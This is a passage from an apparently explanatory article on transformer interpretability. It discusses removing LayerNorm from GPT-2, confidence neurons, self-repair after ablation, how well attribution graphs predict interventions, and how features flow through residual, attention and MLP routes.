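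The neurons act as a hedge against confident errors. The strongest one in GPT-2 small slightly raises the loss when the model's prediction is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. It also becomes more active when text repeats, which is when the model's predictions are most confident. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model the same 100 tokens twice in a row. When they stopped the neuron from rising above its average first-pass activation during the repeat, the entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty, fell by up to 70%.

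Induction heads, which detect repeated text, help activate this neuron. Forcing one of them to attend only to the first token substantially reduced the neuron's activation, and doing the same to two more as well brought it close to its level on the first pass. An earlier component can therefore affect the output through an attention head, then an MLP neuron, then the normalisation scale.

These experiments cover only the last layer, which is followed by just the final normalisation and the output matrix. A similar neuron in a middle layer would need to write to directions that almost none of the later blocks read, and this condition seems much harder to meet. The experiments therefore show that a component can act mainly through normalisation, but not that features in middle layers commonly influence each other this way.

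### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Heimersheim tested whether a model needs the changing scale by replacing $\sigma$ with a constant, its average over a few texts. Replacing it in every layer of GPT-2 small at once broke the model irreparably. But the model could recover when he replaced $\sigma$ in one normalisation step at a time and continued training between replacements.

The order of removal mattered. He first removed the normalisation before each MLP, then the one before each head's queries and keys, and then the one before the values, which was more sensitive. The first token and end-of-text markers have much longer vectors than other tokens, so he gave them a separate constant and phased it out at the end. The loss sometimes jumped to about 20 along the way. The process took about 500 million tokens of training and two hours on one GPU.

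Loss here is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token. On the Pile, a large text collection, the best model without LayerNorm had a loss of 2.900, compared with 2.850 for a copy that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm. Heimersheim roughly estimates that this 0.05 difference is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million. The model did get worse, but not by much considering that LayerNorm is one of its main components.

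*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. The larger models needed an extra training penalty that kept the size of the vectors similar from token to token. GPT-2 XL has about 12 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small but needed only about 2.6 times as much training data. The table shows the loss on a filtered sample of the Pile.

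| Model | Original | Extra training, LayerNorm kept | Extra training, LayerNorm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Without LayerNorm, GPT-2 XL's loss was only 0.025 higher than the original model's. The middle column shows that the extra training alone made all four models slightly worse on this text. For GPT-2 Large, that training accounts for most of the increase, and removing LayerNorm added less than 0.01. Training for longer didn't close the gap between the last two columns, so LayerNorm seems to provide a small benefit that the model can't fully replace.

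On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, although its median loss was almost the same as the original's. Three sequences, which the filter removes, caused the whole increase, with losses on single tokens reaching 5 million. They contained characters or combinations that the extra training text lacked, such as a form feed after a line break. The final normalisation would have prevented errors of that size, because it limits the length of the vector that the output matrix multiplies. The same limit kept the target's reading below 1.2 in the toy example.

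### Interpretability without LayerNorm

Direct logit attribution holds the normalisation scale fixed. In the toy example, suppose a token's logit is the dot product of the normalised vector with $(0.6, 0.8, 0, 0)$. The method attributes a contribution of $1.2/1.5 = 0.80$ to the source. But removing the source lowers the logit only from 1.87 to 1.43, so the true direct effect is 0.44. The difference arises because the shorter vector has a smaller $r$, which increases the second coordinate's contribution.

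Baroni and colleagues measured this error for every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences. It averaged 49% of the size of the true direct effect. Without LayerNorm, the error was exactly zero because the last step is then linear.

An error of 49% seems to conflict with the finding that freezing the scale made no significant difference for random neurons. One likely reason is that a whole attention head writes a much larger vector than a single neuron, so removing it changes the scale more. The two experiments also used different measures, the logit of one token and the loss. Rescaling can raise or lower all the logits together, which counts as an error in one token's logit but hardly changes the probabilities, so it hardly changes the loss. It is unclear which of these differences matters more.

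Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 small made no significant difference to the errors in attribution patching. Researchers had expected LayerNorm to be a major source of these errors, because its derivative leaves out any change along the input vector's current direction. Baroni and colleagues compared attribution patching's estimates with real interventions on the residual stream before each block, using 480 prompts of the "John gave a drink to" type. The result suggests that the other nonlinearities, in attention and the MLPs, are the main cause, although the test covered only one task in the smallest of the four GPT-2 models.

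The models without LayerNorm are also a good check on the account of confidence neurons. Replacing any of the top three confidence neurons with its average activation increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. That version was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 for the original. Baroni and colleagues suspect that losing these neurons is only part of the reason, since attention and the MLPs also have to process inputs that vary more in size.

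### What removal shows about the original model

Experiments by Baroni and colleagues clearly support the claim that a GPT-2 model can learn to predict text almost as well without LayerNorm. Their paper draws the broader conclusion that LayerNorm can't play a substantial role in language modelling. But the original models stop working when a constant replaces the changing scale everywhere and they get no further training, so they do use that scale. The function of the confidence neurons, for example, depended on LayerNorm and disappeared with it, though the average loss rose only a little.

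Training also changed the models in other ways. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector grows to a length of about 3,600, nearly ten times that of other tokens. In the version without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500. The share of heads that give at least 30% of their attention to the first token fell from 55% to 45%. A circuit found in the version without LayerNorm may therefore work differently in the original, and Heimersheim says it is unknown whether such findings would transfer.

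Heimersheim takes the small loss in performance from removing normalisation as evidence that holding the scale fixed, as attribution graphs do, probably doesn't hide important behaviour. This evidence is limited because the two methods fix the scale differently. An attribution graph fixes each denominator at its value on one prompt, which leaves the original run unchanged, while the models without normalisation use the same constant for every text. The accuracy of the graph's predictions depends on how much an intervention changes $r$, which one can measure directly in the original model.

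### Newer models and other placements

Baroni and colleagues studied only GPT-2 and left newer models to future work. A switch from LayerNorm to RMSNorm shouldn't matter much in itself, given how similar the formulas are. Size could matter more, since the largest of these models has only 1.5 billion parameters. Where a model applies normalisation also changes what a source can do. For a block $B$, the three common arrangements are

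$$\text{after the addition:}\quad x' = N(x + B(x)),$$

$$\text{before the block:}\quad x' = x + B(N(x)),$$

$$\text{before and after the block:}\quad x' = x + N_2(B(N_1(x))).$$

When normalisation is applied after each block's output is added to the stream, as was common in early transformers, it rescales the stream itself. If the sum is $(2, 2, 1, 0)$, dividing by its root mean square of 1.5 reduces the source's contribution from 2 to 1.33, and the next block's normalisation rescales it again. The virtual weight between two features must therefore include the scale factor from every normalisation between them. In GPT-2 and most later models, normalisation is applied only to each block's input, so the source's vector stays in the stream at its original size.

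In the third arrangement, as in Gemma 3, strengthening one feature that a block writes weakens the others it writes at that token. Suppose $(2, 2, 1, 0)$ is now a block's output. After normalisation, the source's part is 1.33. If the source's activation doubles, this part rises only to 1.75 instead of 2.67, and everything else the block writes at that token shrinks by 35%. Every later layer receives these smaller vectors, whereas in GPT-2 the rescaling affects one block's input at a time.

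This arrangement also limits the length of the vector a block can add, apart from the learned gains in $\gamma$. A confidence neuron could no longer lengthen the stream freely, and would partly displace the rest of its own MLP's output. Removing normalisation from such a model might be harder than in GPT-2, because replacing $N_2$ with a constant would let the size of each block's output vary in a way the model never had to handle in training.

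A model can also be trained without dividing by the vector's size. Baroni and colleagues cite work from the same year finding that language models still work when normalisation is replaced with the function $\tanh(\alpha x)$, applied to each coordinate separately. In such a model, a strong source would push the coordinates it writes to towards the function's upper or lower limit. It would therefore interfere mainly with features that share those coordinates, instead of weakening everything else by the same factor.

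## How influence builds up over many layers

A feature at layer 5 can affect a feature at layer 12 through any of the blocks in between. Each block reads a residual stream that earlier blocks have already changed, so the effects of individual layers multiply. A researcher can calculate the product by freezing every nonlinear quantity at its value on one prompt, which turns each block into a matrix.

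### Expanding two layers by hand

Let $A_\ell$ be the matrix for the attention block of layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ the matrix for its MLP, with the slope of every neuron frozen. Both act on the vectors at all token positions together. The MLP reads the stream after attention has added to it, so a small change $\Delta x$ that enters a layer leaves it as

$$(I + F)(I + A)\,\Delta x = (I + A + F + FA)\,\Delta x.$$

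In the term $FA$, attention moves the change and the MLP then acts on the result. Two layers in a row give sixteen terms:

$$(I+F_2)(I+A_2)(I+F_1)(I+A_1) = \underbrace{I}_{\text{residual only}} + \underbrace{A_1 + A_2 + A_2A_1}_{\text{attention only}} + \underbrace{F_1 + F_2 + F_2F_1}_{\text{MLP only}} + \text{mixed}.$$

The nine mixed terms are $F_1A_1$, $F_2A_1$, $F_2A_2$, $A_2F_1$, $F_2A_2A_1$, $F_2F_1A_1$, $A_2F_1A_1$, $F_2A_2F_1$ and $F_2A_2F_1A_1$. In every path, the residual stream carries the change past any blocks the path skips. In the path $A_1$, for example, attention acts in the first layer and the residual stream carries the result past $F_1$, $A_2$ and $F_2$.

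Mixed paths contribute a larger share of the total as the distance between layers grows. Suppose each block reads the component along the source's direction and adds a tenth of it back at the same token. The source's contribution then grows by a factor of $1.1^4 = 1.46$ over two layers (four blocks) and $1.1^{14} = 3.80$ over seven layers (14 blocks). The table shows how much of each total comes from each kind of path.

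| Path | Two layers | Seven layers |
|---|---|---|
| Residual only | 68% | 26% |
| Attention only | 14% | 25% |
| MLP only | 14% | 25% |
| Mixed | 3% | 24% |

Attention's share of the seven-layer total depends on how the mixed paths are counted. Counting only the pure attention paths gives 25%. Removing every attention block lowers the total by 49%, because the mixed paths disappear too. Removing every MLP also lowers it by 49%. Together with the residual path's 26%, these shares add up to 124%, because the mixed paths are counted twice. Splitting the mixed paths equally gives attention and the MLPs 37% each, but no experiment can show which split is right, because a mixed path needs both kinds of block. If some blocks write back negative amounts, paths can cancel, and one route's share can exceed 100%.

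The number of terms also depends on the model's architecture. In Pythia, attention and the MLP in a layer read the same input, so there is no $FA$ term within a layer. Two layers then give nine terms, and only two of them combine attention and the MLP.

Attribution graphs treat the MLPs differently, since transcoder features stand in for them. Between two features, the frozen map $J$ contains only residual and attention steps. Ameisen and colleagues write it as a sum over paths $p$ through the $n$ layers between the features:

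$$J = \sum_p \pi_n \cdots \pi_2\,\pi_1, \qquad \pi_i = I \ \text{ or } \ \alpha^h M_h.$$

Each step $\pi_i$ either leaves the vector unchanged or multiplies it by one head's attention weight and OV matrix. For two layers, the sum over these paths is $I + A_1 + A_2 + A_2A_1$. Paths through an MLP become chains of two or more edges, with at least one other feature in between.

### Amplification chains

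The same multiplication applies to the edges in a chain of features. For example, with ordinary transcoders, one per layer, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" produced a path of seven Copenhagen features. Ameisen and colleagues call this amplification. If the residual stream grows by 4.5% per layer, as in much of GPT-2 XL, a feature has to grow by about as much to keep its share of the input to later blocks.

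A cross-layer transcoder collapses the chain into features at layer 1, so its graphs have shorter paths. For one analogy prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for ordinary transcoders. Shorter paths also make tracing more reliable, because a path ends at an error node wherever the dictionary lacks the right feature. If a dictionary has a 90% chance of containing the right feature at each layer, the chance of finding all the features in a seven-layer chain is only 48%.

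Two graphs for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" show how these losses add up. With either type of transcoder, about 80% of the input to the important nodes came from sources other than errors. But in the cross-layer graph, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced all the way back to the prompt, compared with 37% in the per-layer graph.

The shorter graph can leave out computation that the model performs. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then strengthen each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this mutual strengthening. If it happens in the model, suppressing the Denmark features in a middle layer should weaken the Copenhagen features in later layers. If the cross-layer graph is right, suppressing them should have no such effect, because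 the layer-1 features have already determined the Copenhagen features' output at every later layer.

### Layers that partly undo the one before

Later layers can also reduce what an earlier layer wrote. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two outputs are equally long, the second layer removes about a fifth of what the first one wrote. The outputs of layers further apart were mostly orthogonal or slightly aligned. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of each model, and it developed during pretraining.

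Two layers can have opposite outputs without one responding to the other, so Patrawala and colleagues tested for a response by scaling a layer's output between zero and twice its normal size before the next layer read it. The opposition grew almost linearly with the scale. When they removed the output completely, the next layer wrote in the same direction as the missing output, especially early in the model.

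They also examined which directions the next layer opposes. If a change $\Delta$ enters a layer and the layer's response along that direction is $\lambda\Delta$, the change leaving the layer is $(1+\lambda)\Delta$. They measured $\lambda$ for the fifty directions that held most of the previous layer's output. In pairs of layers with correction, the values clustered near −1, which erases the change, and near 0.5, which strengthens it by half. In other pairs, the values clustered near zero.

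Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. For instance, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at the "202" in "1,808,202", and the next might remove the wrong ones. They didn't test this idea. Their fifty directions aren't features and cover only a little over 15% of the output's variance. The evidence that neighbouring layers counteract each other is much stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

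GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show the effect, possibly because their designs include dropout. Since much of the work on features uses GPT-2, this difference is a good reason to repeat the GPT-2 results on persistence in newer models.

### What happens when a component is removed

If later layers respond to what an earlier component writes, removing that component also changes their responses. The total effect of the removal may then be much smaller than the component's direct effect. Researchers call this self-repair.

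In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how later layers compensate for changes to an earlier one, using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that was completing factual statements. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though the replacement also deprived later layers of information. In one example, replacing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLPs that had been lowering the answer's score also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, so it could not have learned from dropout to cope with missing parts.

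Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads on ordinary text and measured self-repair, which they defined as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed some repair, but it was usually incomplete. It also varied greatly between tokens, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

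Part of this repair comes from normalisation. Let $S$ be the final normalisation scale before the removal, $S'$ the scale after it, and $\Delta D$ the change in the head's direct effect. If no later block responds, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D.$$

Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so $S/S'$ is slightly above 1 and everything else in the logit grows. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect and the logit falls by only 0.21.

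Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, on the tokens where the head matters most. Elsewhere they describe the figure as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. They limited each token's value to between 0 and 100% before averaging because the raw ratios were often extreme, and they present the result as a rough indication. Their finding that the type of ablation matters is more secure. For one head of Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the tokens where the head matters most when they replaced its output with one from other text, and on all of those tokens when they replaced it with zero.

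Another mechanism is called anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of the direct effect in over 40% of cases. In Pythia-160M, the neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt.

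### Backup or released opposition

In anti-erasure, no other component takes over the missing component's job, though the effect looks like repair. The path expansion already accounts for it, with one path contributing 1 and another contributing −0.7. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent self-repair is the release of opposition already present in the intact model. On this view, replacing a component's output with zero, an average or a value from another text removes different amounts of the same thing. The paper tests the idea on four instruction-tuned models and on GPT-2 small's circuit for the "John gave a drink to" task.

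Released opposition may not fully explain how later heads compensate for removed ones. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one after another from Pythia-410M. Heads that normally suppress copied tokens gradually stopped suppressing them, which is released opposition, but backup heads also contributed more. The study then left the retrieval heads in place and hid only their direct contribution from selected later heads. The suppressing heads still responded, while the backup heads barely changed or contributed slightly less. The backup heads therefore probably react to changes that reach them through other components.

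A backup can also have no measurable effect until the main component is gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for these backups by removing the main components and measuring how much more each remaining component then matters. If removing a head changes the logit by 0 in the intact model and by 0.8 after the main heads are gone, the increase is 0.8. Measurements on single components of the intact model can fail to distinguish this head from an irrelevant one. On the "John gave a drink to" task, the method found the backup heads documented in earlier research. The paper also applies the method to eight models outside the GPT-2 family.

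One simple mechanism could produce both opposition and backup. Suppose a later layer moves the stream's value along some direction halfway towards a target of 0.6. If an earlier layer has written 1, the later layer adds −0.2. If the earlier layer's output doubles, the later layer adds −0.7, and if that output is missing, it adds 0.3. This matches the pattern that Patrawala and colleagues found when they scaled a layer's output. It also resembles a hypothesis that Rushing and Nanda discuss, in which each layer's input is an estimate of the final output and the layer reduces the error. They note that some heads, such as induction heads, don't fit this hypothesis because they don't seem to be self-repaired.

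### Do attribution graphs predict interventions?

An attribution graph can show one active feature suppressing another as a negative edge. It can't show changes in the normalisation scale, heads that start attending elsewhere (as later heads did in the "Aunt Sally" experiments), or backup features that are inactive on the original prompt. Researchers have to change features in the real model to find out how much these missing effects matter.

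Ameisen and colleagues first needed one number for the influence of a source on a target along all paths. They took the absolute value of every edge and rescaled the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. With these in a matrix $E$, the influence is

$$B = E + E^2 + E^3 + \cdots = (I - E)^{-1} - I,$$

where $E$ holds the direct edges, $E^2$ the two-step paths, and so on. Suppose "Paris" supplies 30% of the input to "France" directly. It also supplies half the input to "capital city", which supplies 40% of the input to "France". The influence is then $0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.5$. It would still be 0.5 if "capital city" suppressed "France", because the absolute values remove the signs.

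The Spearman rank correlation of 0.72 from the section on MLPs compares this influence with the effects of real ablations. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how much each later feature changed, relative to its original activation. The correlation measures how well the graph ranks the effects, so it doesn't test whether the graph gets their sizes or signs right.

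Some of that agreement is almost automatic, because direct edges are nearly certain to pass such a test when attention patterns stay fixed. The 0.72 figure combines direct and indirect influence, so it may overstate how well the graphs predict indirect effects. In the case studies, the researchers typically chose the layers that gave the largest effect, and they often had to set features to negative values to change the output.

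Ameisen and colleagues also ran a stricter test, which compared whole activation vectors. They changed a feature in the 18-layer model and in the simplified model behind the graph, again with attention frozen in both. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of $2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, so the simplified model could be getting the size of the change at that layer about right and its direction about 37 degrees wrong.

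Over more layers, the direction of the simplified model's change gradually becomes less accurate, while its size can become very inaccurate, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the model lacks the normalisation denominators that would limit the effect of a larger vector. If this made the simplified model overshoot by 20% per layer, its change would be 3.6 times too large after seven layers. Repeating the test with the real model's denominators also frozen would show whether they are the cause. Per-layer transcoders gave similar directions, but in the largest dictionaries their errors grew slightly faster after several layers, which is some evidence in favour of the shorter paths.

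### Replications by other groups

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tried the method on a task that researchers already understood. GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and earlier work had found MLP neurons that promote years above the starting year and suppress those below it. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features and built a graph for this prompt. Many of the most influential features promoted larger numbers.

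But some of the features worked differently from the known neurons. The top feature for the answer "18" promoted large years almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 after 90. Another was active only for starting years between 6 and 14. Goodfire selected the features from a single prompt, so the model may use other features for other years. The comparison also used only what each feature adds directly to the output and left out how later layers respond.

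In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small models on five languages and traced how the models choose the output language. Features in the middle layers were mostly shared between languages. A small set of features in the last layers received information about the language from early features and token embeddings, so this influence crosses most of the model. The researchers could suppress one language and substitute another by changing these late features, which is good evidence that the features do what the graph suggests.

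*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) builds two graphs for each prompt in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. One traces the next token, and the other traces the score of a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity in the activations. Ablating the features found only in the next-token graph changed the token in 92–100% of cases and barely affected the probe. Ablating those found only in the toxicity graph lowered Gemma's probe score from 103 to 41 without changing the token. The separation was less clean for truthfulness, where ablating the features found only in the probe graph changed Gemma's token in a quarter of cases and left Llama's probe score unchanged. These ablations remove whole groups of features at once, so they support the graphs' choice of features more than the strengths of individual edges.

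## Which routes carry most of the influence

An attribution graph shows how influence reaches the output on one prompt. Researchers have also tried to find out which route carries most of the influence in general, but they have reached different answers, partly because they measure different things.

| What a dominant route might do | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Account for most features | Match each feature to earlier ones in the stream, or to features in the outputs of attention and the MLP |
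| Change the residual vector most | Compare a layer's input with its output |
| Change a target feature most | Remove what one route contributes and record the target |
| Change the output most | Measure how much of a source's effect on the next-token scores passes through each route |
| Cost most to lose | Freeze, simplify or remove the route and measure the loss on ordinary text |

Suppose ten features are active at a token after some layer. Eight were already in the residual stream, the MLP added one, and attention added one. The vector the MLP added is twice as long as the one attention added, but attention's feature represents the name the model has to output next. In this case, the residual stream carries the most features, the MLP changes the vector most, and attention has the largest effect on the output.

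Some of these tests can't rank all four routes. If we measure how much each route changes the vector, the residual stream comes last by definition, because it only carries forward what is already there. Normalisation never introduces a feature of its own, so it scores zero when we count the features each route introduces.

### Where features come from

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev and colleagues traced the origins of features in the 26-layer model Gemma 2 2B. For each feature in the residual stream after a layer, they looked for the most similar write direction in each of three other dictionaries: one for the stream before the layer, one for the attention output and one for the MLP output. They trained the attention dictionaries themselves because the public ones describe vectors inside the attention block, which have 2,048 dimensions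 instead of the stream's 2,304.

The cosine similarities of the best matches give four cases, with separate limits for "high" and "low" at each layer.

| Match in the previous stream | Match in the MLP or attention output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Translated: the feature was already there |
| High | High | Processed: a block changed an existing feature |
| Low | High | Newborn: a block created the feature |
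| Low | Low | Unexplained by any single match |

Features in two dictionaries can have similar directions without being active on the same token. If an attention head copies "Paris" from an earlier token, the previous layer's dictionary probably has a "Paris" feature too, but that feature is inactive at the token that receives the copy. Laptev and colleagues therefore also used four collections of text to check which matching features were active at the same time as the target feature. If none were, they labelled the target "from nowhere".

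The features' origins changed with depth. In layers 0 to 5, many features either had no identified source or came from the previous layer's residual stream, and the pattern was unstable. It was fairly stable from layer 6 to layer 15. From layer 16 onwards, a growing share came from the previous layer's residual stream. Features that came only from the MLP peaked around layer 18 and then declined, so the last layers seem to introduce fewer new features. The pattern in the late layers also differed between types of text, including Python code and simple children's stories.

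Few features had an active match in the attention output. Laptev and colleagues suspected that their own attention dictionaries were the cause, but they found a somewhat similar pattern with public dictionaries for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

Researchers tested for causation by removing a feature's matched predecessor from the activations and checking whether the feature switched off. Removing the best match switched the feature off much more often than removing one picked at random from the top five matches, but for predecessors in the MLP and attention outputs, the two choices worked about equally well.

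For features that persist in the residual stream, the test partly succeeds automatically, because removing the earlier feature also directly reduces the later one. If their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, removing a vector of length 2 along the earlier direction reduces the component along the later direction by 1.8, before any block responds. A successful test therefore confirms that the stream carried the vector, but it doesn't show how much the blocks contributed.

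### What matching by direction misses

Cosine matching can fail when several features combine to form a target. If a target direction is the sum of three perpendicular parts of equal length, its cosine similarity with each part is only 0.58, so all three matches may look weak.

In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste and colleagues compared cosine matching with the changes that an MLP causes. They worked with triples: a feature $s$ in the stream before a layer, a feature $u$ in the layer's MLP output, and a target $t$ in the stream after the layer. They first encoded the stream with and without the MLP's output, to find which targets the MLP changed. Then they ranked the triples by

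$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[t \mid s,u] - \mathbb{E}[t \mid s] - \mathbb{E}[t \mid u] + \mathbb{E}[t]}{\text{standard deviation of } t},$$

where each $\mathbb{E}$ is the target's average activation on tokens where the listed features are active. The score is high when $s$ and $u$ together predict more of the target than each does separately.

A high score shows only a correlation, so they also removed $u$ from the MLP output on tokens where $s$ and $u$ were both active. They called the effect strong if the target changed by at least two of its standard deviations. Between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M, 38,125 of 262,735 triples met this threshold. In 88.0% of those, neither $s$ nor $u$ had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the target. Even with a cut-off of 0.4, matching features by cosine similarity would have missed 62.1%.

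Among the 3,211 triples where $u$ and $t$ had a similarity of at least 0.7, 70% showed a strong effect, but those made up only about 6% of all strong triples. A close match in the MLP output is therefore decent evidence that the MLP wrote the feature, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it didn't, so counts based on cosine similarity probably underestimate the MLP's contribution.

Droste and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they removed $s$ and measured $u$. In 92% of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, the MLP feature changed by at least two standard deviations. So a target feature that seems to originate in the MLP can depend heavily on a feature that was already in the residual stream. The earlier feature influences the target through the MLP, and the target is new only in the sense that no similar direction came before it.

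Two standard deviations is a fairly small change if the standard deviation is computed over all tokens, because most features are usually off. A feature that is active with strength 10 on 1% of tokens has a standard deviation of about 1, so a change of 2, a fifth of its normal strength, would count as strong. The 88% is also a share of triples. The same $u$ and $t$ can appear in several triples with different stream features, so matching could miss a quite different share of target features.

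Cosine matching did better in Gemma-3-4B, between layers 21 and 22. Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked of 231,198 triples and found strong effects in 12,139. Matching with a threshold of 0.7 missed 53.6% of these, and lowering the threshold to 0.4 reduced that to 18.9%. Ranking triples by the similarity of $u$ and $t$ recovered 68% of the strong ones, while ranking by the similarity of $s$ and $t$ recovered 14%.

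The Gemma test used a different model, depth and type of dictionary, and a selected set of triples, so it's unclear which of these explains the improvement. Neither test measured the effect of attention. The results correct how much influence is attributed to MLPs based on origin counts, but they don't show how MLPs rank against the other routes.

### Why whole layers look almost linear

A 2024 paper by Razzhigaev and colleagues, *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, seemed to favour the residual stream much more strongly. They fitted the best linear map from the vectors entering a layer to those leaving it, in model families including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM. The fit between adjacent layers scored about 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

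Much of a linear map's high score at predicting a layer's output from its input comes from the addition in each block. Suppose a layer adds a vector one tenth as long as the stream, at right angles to it, and no linear map can predict any of that vector. Copying the input to the output leaves an error of 1% of the stream's squared length, so the score is still about 0.99. The layer's whole contribution is nonlinear in this example, but it is small compared with what the stream already held.

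Razzhigaev and colleagues found that linearity fell when they subtracted the residual part and measured only what each layer added. They linked the high original score to the small size of these additions. That score is good evidence that one layer changes the vector only a little, but weak evidence that the change is linear or unimportant. Even a small addition in the right direction can push a target feature over its threshold.

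They also found that they could remove or linearise some of the most linear blocks without much effect on the loss. This agrees with Balogh's later finding that replacing a single MLP did very little harm in some layers but ruined the model in others. An average over layers would therefore hide the ones that matter most.

Jamil and Kapadia (2026), in *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention*, simplified attention instead. They split the matrix of attention scores into a symmetric part, which stays the same when two tokens swap roles, and an antisymmetric part, which changes sign. They associate the antisymmetric part with moving information between positions. In 1,776 heads from five trained models, this part used far fewer dimensions than the heads' weights allow.

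They also trained models with a new design, S-D attention, which keeps the two parts separate. In a 125-million-parameter version, linearising the attention in the first seven layers raised perplexity by less than 5%, while models with standard attention failed under the same change. The damage from removing attention's nonlinearity therefore depends heavily on how the model learned to use it. The same is true of LayerNorm, which GPT-2 can work without only after further training.

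These replacement results aren't a fair basis for ranking the routes. Balogh's main figures come from replacing one MLP at a time with no further training, while Jamil and Kapadia changed seven layers at once in a model with a special design. A fair comparison would simplify each route in the same model, with the same amount of retraining.

### Direct, attention, MLP and mixed paths

Another approach starts with a small change in the middle of a model and follows it to the output. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, divides the effect among the same four kinds of path as the two-layer expansion in the previous section, and calls the residual-only path the bypass. Let $\tau$ be the full effect to first order. Write $\tau_{-A}$ for the effect when the attention outputs can't respond to the change, $\tau_{-M}$ when the MLP outputs can't, and $\tau_{-AM}$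 when neither can. The four parts are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{bypass} &= \tau_{-AM}, \\
\text{attention-only} &= \tau_{-M} - \tau_{-AM}, \\
\text{MLP-only} &= \tau_{-A} - \tau_{-AM}, \\
\text{mixed} &= \tau - \tau_{-A} - \tau_{-M} + \tau_{-AM}.
\end{aligned}$$

The four contributions always add up to the total effect $\tau$, but they can have opposite signs, so correct measures of a route's influence can disagree. Suppose the bypass contributes 1, attention-only paths 2, MLP-only paths 0.5 and mixed paths −1.5, for a total of 2. Attention-only paths then equal 100% of the total effect, but only 40% of the summed sizes of the four contributions. Blocking every attention response also removes the mixed paths, which lowers the effect by 25%, from 2 to 1.5. Blocking every MLP response instead raises the effect from 2 to 3.

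Shu measures this cancellation with a ratio, which divides the square of the total by the sum of the squared parts:

$$R = \frac{(\sum_i t_i)^2}{\sum_i t_i^2}.$$

If the parts had random signs, $R$ would average 1. A value below 1 means the parts cancel on balance. In the example, $R = 4/7.5 = 0.53$.

The experiments used prompts that give two people's colours, such as "Lina is red and Niko is blue", and then ask about one of them. Shu extracted a direction related to the combination of the two colours and added a vector along that direction to the attention output at the queried name. Shu did this at layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and layer 8 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B, and measured the difference between the scores of the two possible colours.

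Across 256 pairs of names, the paths partly cancelled in both models. Each number in the table is the amount one pair of paths adds to or subtracts from $R$. The third model, ViT-B/16, classifies images, and the changes to its input were to background textures.

| Pair of paths | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-only and mixed | −0.262 | −0.332 | −0.157 |
| Bypass and MLP-only | −0.213 | −0.108 | −0.061 |
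| Attention-only and MLP-only | −0.023 | −0.006 | −0.020 |

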